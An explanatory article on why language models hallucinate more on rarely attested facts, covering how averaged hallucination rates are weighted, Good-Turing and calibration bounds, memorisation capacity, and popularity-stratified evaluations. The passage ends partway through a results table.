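# Language model hallucinations on rare and seldom-checked facts

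## What a hallucination rate averages over

Some of what large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state as fact is false. Researchers call such a false statement a hallucination. Developers, testing firms and journalists often sum up the problem in one number, saying for example that a model "hallucinates 2% of the time". *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news commentary on whether the problem is over, put the error rate of the best models at 0.7% to 1.9% on particular tests, and added that error rates had not fallen evenly across uses.

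A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of answers, so it depends on what the testers asked. The same model can have a very different rate on questions about capital cities and film stars than on questions about county officials and footnotes. To use a reported rate of 2%, a reader needs to know which questions produced it.

### The basic terms

Take two questions. What is the capital of France? What is the birthday of the deputy mayor of a small town in Ohio?

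A **hallucination** is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as the answer "Lyon" to the question about France or an invented date for the deputy mayor. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The plausibility matters because a wrong birthday looks just like a right one. The **hallucination rate** is the share of answers that contain a hallucination, although tests differ in which answers they include in the denominator.

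*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, reports two tests of DeepSeek-V3. In the first, the model was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. In the second, it was asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered two or three when there is one. The miscount contradicts the prompt itself, so anyone can spot it by looking at the word. The errors that matter for rare facts are like the wrong birthday, which contradicts the outside world and can't be spotted from the prompt.

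Without web access, the birthday prompt is a **closed-book question**, meaning the model must answer from what it learned in training. With **retrieval**, the model receives documents or search results, perhaps the town's own website, and answers from those. The answer can still be false, since models often add details that the supplied text does not support, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) points out.

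An **abstention** is a response in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer. This is often the best response a closed-book model can give when asked for the deputy mayor's birthday. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three chatbots made up an answer instead of abstaining, and one of them answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A model can lower its hallucination rate by learning more facts or by abstaining more often, and the rate alone does not show which happened.

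Models pick up most of their facts in **pretraining**, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. Many texts follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the model learns to do the same. It also learns that some date should follow "The deputy mayor's date of birth is". **Post-training** is the later stages of training, which turn the pretrained model into an assistant. In these stages, the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and it can learn to reply "I don't know".

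### Why most facts are rare

People writing about a country's government, football clubs or airports often mention its capital, while a deputy mayor's birthday appears only in some of the texts about the deputy mayor. Kalai and colleagues make the same contrast between Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts, and a birthday that appears once, in an obituary. Journalists, biographers and encyclopedia editors also tend to write about people who have already been written about.

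Zipf's law illustrates how lopsided the result can be. Under this law, the nth most common word in a body of text appears roughly 1/n as often as the most common one, so the second most common appears about half as often. If mentions of a million subjects followed the same rule, and the most popular subject had a million mentions, the top 1,000 subjects (0.1% of them) would receive about 52% of all mentions. The bottom 500,000 would share less than 5%, with fewer than two mentions each.

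Real subjects will not follow that curve exactly, but similar curves appear elsewhere. Under Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about scientific publishing, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². In a group of 155 authors, about 100 would have written a single paper and one would have written ten.

The **long tail** is the very large number of facts that each appear in few texts, and a **rare fact** is any fact in it. The phrase comes from statistics and business, and *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) applied it to what language models learn. The tail has no natural starting point, so each study has to choose its own cutoff.

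Some facts about famous people are rare too. Thousands of texts connect Einstein with relativity, but far fewer name any of his landlords. A test about famous people may therefore include many questions about rare facts, so sorting questions by the person's fame only approximates sorting them by the rarity of the fact.

A fact can also be rare in text but common in questions to a chatbot, or the reverse. Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that training examples and later prompts follow the same distribution, but they call this assumption unrealistic. The average hallucination rate depends directly on how often people ask each question, while a fact's frequency in text affects the average only by changing the model's chance of getting the fact wrong.

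### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose a tester sorts the questions into **strata**, groups of questions of similar rarity whose error rates the tester reports separately. Every question goes into exactly one stratum. Then:

average hallucination rate = sum over strata of (share of questions in the stratum × error rate in the stratum)

This is bookkeeping, and it holds whatever the reason for the errors. Say the test has N questions, of which n₁ fall in stratum 1, n₂ in stratum 2 and so on, and the model hallucinates on m₁ of the questions in stratum 1, m₂ in stratum 2 and so on. The average rate is all the errors over all the questions:

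(m₁ + m₂ + …) / N = (n₁/N) × (m₁/n₁) + (n₂/N) × (m₂/n₂) + …

In each product, the first factor is a share of questions and the second is an error rate. The two only need to use the same denominator. If a test leaves out abstentions, for instance, the shares must be based on the questions the model answered.

Kalai and colleagues write the error rate the same way, with every prompt as its own stratum. They multiply the probability that a prompt comes up by the probability that the model gives an erroneous response to it, and add up the products over all prompts. The first probability depends on the people asking and the second on the model, and readers can't separate the two in a published average without the breakdown.

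Two strata are enough to show the effect. Imagine a model that hallucinates on 1% of questions about common facts and on 21% of questions about rare ones. If 5% of the questions concern rare facts, the average is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21%, which comes to 2%. Other mixes give other averages:

| Share of questions about rare facts | Average hallucination rate | Share of all errors that fall on rare facts |
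|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 53% |
| 20% | 5% | 84% |
| 50% | 11% | 95% |

The model is the same in every row. Even in the top row, where the average looks reassuring, 5% of the questions account for just over half of the errors.

The formula also shows that a 2% average is compatible with a much higher error rate on rare facts. Since no stratum can have a negative error rate, the rate in any one stratum is at most the average divided by that stratum's share of the questions. If rare facts make up 5% of the test, the model could be wrong on up to 40% of them. If they make up 2% or less, it could be wrong on all of them.

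The average can also fall without any improvement on rare facts. Suppose a new version of the imaginary model stopped making errors on common facts but did no better on rare ones. If 5% of questions were about rare facts, its average would drop by nearly half, from 2% to 1.05%, but someone who asks only about small-town officials would get wrong answers as often as before.

Every published hallucination rate is an average over some mix of questions. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives a rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, measured as a share of individual claims. The questions came from ChatGPT's users, and the model could search the web. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim was 4.8%. For the later GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. This is a sensible way for a company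 to measure how its product performs across all its traffic, but it gives a poor estimate for a genealogist, whose questions are nearly all about people who appear in only one or two records.

Some hallucination rates do not measure how well a model remembers facts. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, runs a well-known leaderboard on which each model summarizes articles supplied in the prompt. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries, excluding refusals, that Vectara's detection program flags. When Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 generally longer and harder ones, the top models' rates were much higher than before. Vectara also reworded its instructions to the models, so the new articles may not explain the whole increase.

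Vectara's new dataset contains 3,792 low-complexity articles and 3,939 high-complexity ones, and the models' hallucination rates were consistently higher on the complex articles. The two groups differ in the difficulty of the text rather than the rarity of the facts, but the averaging works the same way. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, a model's overall rate is about midway between its rates on the two groups. A firm that summarizes only technical manuals should expect a rate closer to the higher one.

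### Three claims that need separate evidence

So a low average is compatible with a high error rate on rare facts, but this doesn't show that models have such a rate, or that it would matter much if they did. The case for worrying about rare facts rests on three claims: errors are concentrated there, people most need help there, and people are least able to check the answers there. If all three hold, the average is a bad guide to the harm that hallucinations do, but much less follows from only one. People tend to treat the three as a single claim, though evidence for any one of them is little evidence for the other two.

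To find out whether errors concentrate on rare facts, a tester has to compare error rates between strata, using a measure of rarity that does not depend on the errors. If the tester calls a fact obscure because models get it wrong, the claim that errors concentrate on obscure facts is true by definition. Rarity is at best one cause among several. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, for example, has nothing to do with rare facts. Kalai and colleagues also point out that made-up references are a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned repeatedly, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other works' references.

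Error rates cannot show whether people need models more for rare facts than for common ones, because that depends on what people ask and what is at stake in the answer. They may, since someone who wants the capital of France probably knows it already or can find it anywhere, while someone who wants the dates of an obscure official may have nowhere else to look. But perhaps hardly anyone asks about such facts, or people ask out of idle curiosity. In that case models could be terrible on rare facts and the low average would still be a fair description of most people's experience. Errors about rare facts are also not necessarily more serious. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym is less serious than a hallucination about an elevator's capacity limit, and a mistake about the dose of a very common painkiller could do more harm than most errors about minor officials.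 Settling the question requires records of what people ask models and what they do with the answers.

Whether an error gets caught depends on the reader and on what sources exist. Most adults would catch "Lyon". To catch a false birthday for the deputy mayor, a reader has to suspect it and then find the one obituary or register that has the right date. It is therefore plausible that readers catch fewer errors about rare facts, but there are exceptions. A clerk with access to a legal database can expose an invented court case in a minute, while nearly everyone may miss a popular misconception about a famous event because they believe it themselves. The people who ask about rare facts may also be specialists who would spot a mistake at once. Settling the question requires evidence of how often readers look up answers and how many of the errors they find.

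## Why training makes rare facts unreliable

A model cannot learn a birthday that none of its training texts mention. Statisticians can estimate how much those texts leave out, and researchers have used that estimate to derive a minimum hallucination rate for one kind of model. Rare facts are also unreliable because a model has limited capacity, and training fills it with common material first.

### Estimating what the corpus left out

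Suppose a training corpus consists of ten statements about birthdays, all of them true.

| Person | Statements giving the person's birthday |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 4 |
| Marie Curie | 3 |
| A deputy mayor | 1 |
| A church organist | 1 |
| A county surveyor | 1 |

Three of the ten statements are the only one about their person, so the **singleton rate** is 3/10, or 30%. The denominator is the number of statements, counting repeats. (Three of the five people appear once, but that 60% plays no part in the argument.)

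If the same writers produce an eleventh statement, we can estimate the chance that it concerns somebody new with the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. This estimate equals the singleton rate, so it is about 30%. It works by treating one of the ten existing statements, picked at random, as the new one. The other nine don't mention the person it concerns if that person is the deputy mayor, the organist or the surveyor, but they do if it is Einstein or Curie. The chance of picking somebody absent from the rest is therefore exactly 3 in 10.

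Statisticians call the probability that the next statement is new the missing mass. Ten statements are far too few to estimate it reliably. A bound used in the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the truth, where N is the number of statements. At 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points for a million statements. For ten statements it is nearly 200 points, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100.

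Collecting more text does not eliminate facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, observe that under power laws, the lopsided distributions that Zipf's and Lotka's laws describe, a constant fraction of subjects often appears exactly once however large the dataset gets. Developers also work to remove duplicate texts, which leaves fewer repeats.

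### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala use calibration to connect missing facts to hallucinations. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model assigns probabilities to statements, and it is calibrated if the statements it gives a particular probability appear in real text about that often.

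About 30% of new statements will be about people who do not appear in the toy corpus, so a calibrated model has to leave about 30% of its probability for them. Because the corpus gives no information about their birthdays, about 30% of the statements the model generates pair such people with more or less random dates, and 364 out of 365 of those pairs are false. Nearly 30% of the model's output is therefore false, although the corpus contains no errors.

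Prediction and truthful writing pull apart here. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a sentence about why a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should offer "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes such sentences unprompted will mostly invent lunches that never happened. If half of all such posts appeared just once in the training data, a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the posts it wrote. Their simplest bound holds with probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

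hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the corpus is large and false claims far outnumber true ones. In this very simple setting, each document contains at most one fact, there are no prompts, and the training data doesn't show which unseen claims are true.

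Kalai and colleagues later added prompts and abstentions. They did it by comparing two tasks: generating a true statement, and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They proved that a calibrated model that sorts badly must also generate badly. Without prompts, their Theorem 1 is:

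err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the sorting task ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are errors picked evenly at random. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
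- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all plausible ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, there are 365 possible statements, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the date, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorting rule marks all of them as errors and is wrong only about the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

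The proof treats the two kinds of sorting error separately. A false statement above the threshold adds more than 1/|E| to the model's generation errors but only half of 1/|E| to its sorting errors, which explains the factor of 2. A true statement below the threshold has received less probability than it should. If the model is calibrated, though, statements below the threshold make up the same share of its output as they do of real text. The true ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

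For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, there is one more trick. Answers missing from the corpus cannot influence training, so one may as well imagine that somebody draws them at random after training has finished. A sorting rule that was already in place does no better on them than a coin toss. Its error rate is therefore about half the missing mass. Doubling gives the missing mass itself, and the Good-Turing estimate replaces that with the singleton rate, sr. With probability of at least 99%:

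err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The new symbol, min|E_c|, is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. With a billion training examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving a minimum hallucination rate of about 19%, minus δ. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 points, so the result is strong only for large corpora.

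The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data and guesses evenly on the rest, and its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. This model gets every singleton right and errs only on facts that never appeared in the data. The singletons are used only to estimate how many of those facts there are. So the theorem doesn't show that models get once-seen facts wrong. That claim needs evidence about how well models learn and store what they have seen.

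### Where the bound does not apply

The bound constrains a model only if δ is small, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities by a common factor would reduce its training loss, so training would tend to correct the imbalance.

Post-training can undo this calibration. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before it. The singleton rate is therefore no longer a lower limit on the hallucination rate of the post-trained models people use. A model that answers every question with "I don't know", for example, never hallucinates. Its δ on the toy corpus would be 1, so the bound no longer implies any hallucination. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn readers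 against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

Adding more "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the theorem holds even when the text contains plenty of it. A calibrated model abstains about as often as "I don't know" appears in its training text, whether or not it has the answer. Post-training has to teach the model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but tests that reward guessing discourage this.

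The theorem also averages over prompts that resemble the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when prompts differ from that data. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about celebrities could see an error rate far below the singleton rate.

The bound does not predict errors on facts that nearly always appear more than once, such as country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Kalai and Vempala put references to books and articles in the same group. They found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent references, so something else must explain why models make up so many.

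### Tests on controlled data

It is hard to count how often each fact appears in a web-sized corpus, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small datasets whose singleton rate they could set. Their first experiment used true records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated the records according to an adjustable power law, trained bigram models on samples of 10,000, and had each model generate 10,000 new records. A bigram model chooses each entry based only on the one before it.

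As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The direction fits the theory, but the slope of one half is harder to interpret because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied a lot with model type and size, so they used the inequality as a guide and did not test it strictly. Bigram models have the added weakness that they choose the year based only on the genre, so they can combine parts of two true records into a false one.

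The second experiment is closer to modern systems. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Models fine-tuned on data with lower singleton rates again produced fewer hallucinations, and they also learned faster.

The researchers then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating a random 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training. The dataset had a singleton rate of about 28%. This reduced the hallucination rate of T5-Small, the smallest model, by roughly 40%, but increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models. Repeating examples at the start of training instead reduced the GPT-2 models' hallucination by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages did not help any model. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so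 the 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide to them than the 40% reduction, though neither may apply.

The 40% figure comes from free generation, in which the model picks whom to write about. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-Small to complete a fact about a named person, its error rate dipped slightly after the intervention and then settled near its earlier level, whereas without the intervention it kept falling slowly. Their explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it produces those more often and uncertain ones less often. That shift helps little when a user asks about a particular person.

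Kalai and colleagues say the follow-up evidence largely supports their result. Kalai and Vempala reviewed Miao and Kearns's paper. Nobody has run a comparable test on the pretraining of a large model.

### How much a model can store

The theory so far sets no limit on how much a model can memorize. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and they have to store facts as well as grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model has learned.

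Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a language model can store. They trained models from scratch only on biographies of invented people, then calculated how many bits a model must store to recall the facts as accurately as it did. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Their data had 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes about 16 bits.

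How much a model could store depended on exposures, the number of times a fact comes up in training in any wording. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up about eight parameters. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that one pass through a web crawl might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. They call knowledge with 100 exposures rare, but a birthday that appears in a single obituary gets only one exposure per pass.

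Other measurements are similar. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the published range as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The one-layer models in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) had a capacity of at least 2 bits per parameter on datasets of 1,560 or more facts.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a huge public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size but follows a negative exponential in the number of passes, so each further pass adds less, according to *Beyond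 the Black Box* (2026).

These estimates assume that the model trains only on facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of junk text for every part of useful text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact. More exposures recovered most of the loss, but even at 1,000, capacity was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of the useful text cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the models learned to prioritize facts from the marked source.

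### Why rare facts go first

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model may learn almost none of a set of facts if they make up too little of its training data. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when the share was 25% or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero accuracy up to a share of 30% but reached 80% at a share of 40%.

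Longer training barely helped. With the share at 20%, Gu and colleagues kept training the smaller model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's facts-only training, a third as many exposures were enough. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on what else it could use its capacity for, as well as on how often it sees the fact.

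Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, in which each item has a size and a value. Suppose storing any birth date takes 16 bits. Each time the date appears in training, a model that has stored it saves up to 16 bits of prediction loss compared with guessing. Storing a date that appears 1,000 times therefore saves up to 16,000 bits in total, while storing one that appears once saves up to 16, though both take the same space. A model that minimizes its average loss should store the most frequent facts first and run out of space before it reaches the rare ones. Rare facts also compete with general web text, since using a little more space for common phrasing may reduce the loss more than storing a thousand obscure birthdays would. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) credits Pan and colleagues (2025) with reaching the same conclusion by treating models as data compressors.

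A follow-up experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this account. When they removed a random part of the biographies, the remaining ones appeared more often in the same amount of training, and the models memorized more biographies in total. Larger models also have a lower cut-off, so they start to learn when biographies make up a smaller share of the training data. The largest model Gu and colleagues tested had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so their thresholds can't be assumed to hold for those.

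Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, address a question the arguments above don't answer, which is why a model with too little memory makes things up instead of giving no answer. In their setting, every true fact is in the training data, so the Good-Turing argument doesn't apply. Their hypothetical model has to give each plausible statement a confidence score between 0 and 1, using limited memory. When true statements are a tiny fraction of plausible ones, the memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of scores for true statements and the distribution for false ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

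In the simplest case, a model that accepts every true statement and a fraction ε of the false ones needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact. Each additional bit halves ε, so it removes fewer errors than the bit before it. Every person has 364 wrong birthdays, so at an ε of 1% the model would still accept between three and four false dates for each true one.

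Guo and Li also proved that a model with too little memory to store every fact minimizes the usual training loss by being confident about all the true facts and equally confident about some false ones. Forgetting facts or being vague about everything gives a higher loss. They found the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books. Unlike the knapsack account, their analysis treats all facts as equally important, so it doesn't predict which ones a model will fail to store. A model with the same memory can accept fewer false statements by rejecting more true ones.

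Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited storage may also explain some of the invented references, because a model's parameters have to encode many things besides article titles. When Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong, although CVs and library catalogs repeat this kind of fact. If storage is the problem, larger models should do better on such titles, though not on facts that no training text mentions, such as some people's birthdays. There is evidence that the leading models already store most of the facts that researchers have tested.

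## Sorting facts by how rare they are, and how errors change with rarity

To compare error rates by rarity, a tester first has to sort the questions by how rare their facts are. Ideally, she would count the training texts that state each fact. But most developers keep their training data secret, and even an open corpus can't be counted exactly because writers can word the same fact in many ways. Testers therefore use a **popularity measure**, a countable stand-in for how often a fact appeared in the training data.

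| Popularity measure | What the tester counts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documents | Training documents that mention both the subject and the answer | Closest to the fact itself | Needs the training data and a lot of computing |
| Exact phrases | Places where a string of words appears in an open corpus | Exact and repeatable | Misses other wordings and mixes up namesakes |
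| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | Cheap, and works for any model | Tracks readers' interest in the subject, not texts about the fact |
| Database entries | Statements or links about the subject in a database such as Wikidata | Cheap, and works for any model | Depends on what editors happened to add |
| Specialist counts | Uses of a term in, say, hospital notes | Covers technical terms | The model may never have seen those texts |

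### Documents that mention both the subject and the answer

The most thorough count is in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence, because earlier research had found that a text naming both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact too. They used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches them to database entries, so "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same man.

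Running the linker over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The questions came from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers dropped every question with no matching document, assuming the linker had failed, so their results don't cover facts missing from the corpus. They also read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If a question has 100 matching documents, then, only about 33 may contain enough to answer it.

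Accuracy rose steeply with the number of matching documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were about 10 matching documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Results were similar for smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family, and for questions from the Natural Questions collection.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried two simpler counts, the number of documents that mention the question's subject and the number that mention the answer. Both predicted accuracy across all the questions, but neither did among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that any measure based on a subject's fame stops predicting accuracy among the rarest facts.

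Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves, so the researchers checked how well people answered them. Five annotators had answered the same Natural Questions items with the background text in front of them, and the researchers scored one annotator against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Questions about rare facts are therefore not harder to understand, though they could still be harder to answer from memory.

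To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They then grouped questions by number of matching documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), picked 100 from each group, deleted all the documents that matched them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had few.

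The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had about 30% less training. That made it slightly worse overall, but probably not enough to explain a large drop. The experiment is good evidence that models answer common questions well because many documents cover them. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, because the first model answered so few of those questions correctly that accuracy could not drop much further.

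The paper's best-known number, more than 10¹⁸ parameters, is an extrapolation of how large a BLOOM model would have to be to match human accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 matching documents. It extends the almost straight line between the models' accuracy on these items and the logarithm of their size. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ for "competitive" accuracy.) The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would be more than five million times larger still. The people in the comparison could also read the background text, while the models had to answer from memory. The extrapolation is a reason to expect slow progress from size alone within the BLOOM family, but it is a poor forecast of what newer models need.

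### Using an open corpus for a closed model

Kandpal and colleagues could count documents only because the developers of BLOOM and GPT-Neo had published their training data. For other models, a tester can count in an open corpus and hope that the model's training data is similar. Some evidence supports this approach. Across five corpora that different groups had collected separately, the rank correlations between the document counts for TriviaQA questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) likewise used counts from Dolma, the open corpus of the OLMo models, to study Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training data is undisclosed. The approach is riskier for a model trained on many licensed or private texts.

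Exact-phrase search does not need an entity linker. Tools such as *Infini-gram mini* (2025) index internet-scale corpora so that anyone can look up how often a string occurs. The count is exact for the string, but it can differ from the number of times the fact is stated. A search for "Dante was born in Florence" misses "the Florentine-born poet", and a search for a common surname returns mentions of everyone who has it.

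Like Kandpal and colleagues, later work on open corpora found that models recall common facts more accurately than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts occur in OLMo's training data with how well the model recalled them at six points during training. The logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted correct recall across languages. This link appeared early in training and grew stronger.

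### Page views and popularity groups

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measures the popularity of a fact's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views, which take much less computation than entity linking. The researchers also chose page views because developers of models like GPT-3 don't release their data. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by putting Wikidata facts of 16 types into templates such as "Who was the director of [subject]?"

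GPT-3 got 35% of all the questions right but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, which implies roughly 40% on the rest. Two smaller models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, got 15% and 16% of those 4,000 right. Larger models did clearly better on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views but barely better on obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about model size, because the BLOOM models improved steadily on rare questions. The two results are compatible if accuracy on rare questions improves slowly with size.

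The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model Mallen and colleagues tested, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation also depended on the type of fact. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity for film directors but not for countries, where it was high throughout. A model can often guess the country from the subject's name, so some of the 19% on obscure subjects probably comes from guessing.

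*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separated false answers from abstentions by telling models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. PopQA and the document-count study did not make this distinction. *Head-to-Tail* drew about 18,000 questions from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, and ranked the subjects by traffic, such as votes on a film, or by the number of facts recorded about them. The "head" is the top subjects that together account for the first third of all popularity, the "torso" accounts for the second third and the "tail" for the last. Among films, 767 titles make up the head and more than 7.5 million the tail.

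The first three result columns below are shares of all questions. The last is the share of attempted answers that were wrong, calculated from the other columns.

| Model and group | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
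| Llama 2 (70B), head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
| Llama 2 (70B), torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 (70B), tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on a smaller share of the rare questions than of the common ones, because it abstained on nearly two-thirds of the rare ones. Llama 2 abstained about equally often in every group, so its hallucination rate rose with rarity. When they did answer, both models were wrong most often on the rare questions. Rarity lowers the chance of a correct answer, but whether it raises the hallucination rate depends on how reliably the model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong.

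The groups are also relative to their field. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of questions about head films but only 15.8% of questions about head academic subjects, because even leading scholars are far less well known than film stars. A head group in one test can therefore contain rarer facts than a tail group in another.

### Results on newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, but Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison that included GPT-5 in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*. They asked the models to write a free-form text about each of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, sorted into thirds by 2024 page views in the same way as Head-to-Tail. A program split each text into 25 to 30 claims, and a small language model checked whether Wikipedia supported them. The table shows the share of GPT-5's claims in English that the checker found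 unsupported.

| Subject | Evidence | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Subject's own page | 26% | 37% | 50% |
| Rivers | Own page and search results | 34% | 40% | 47% |
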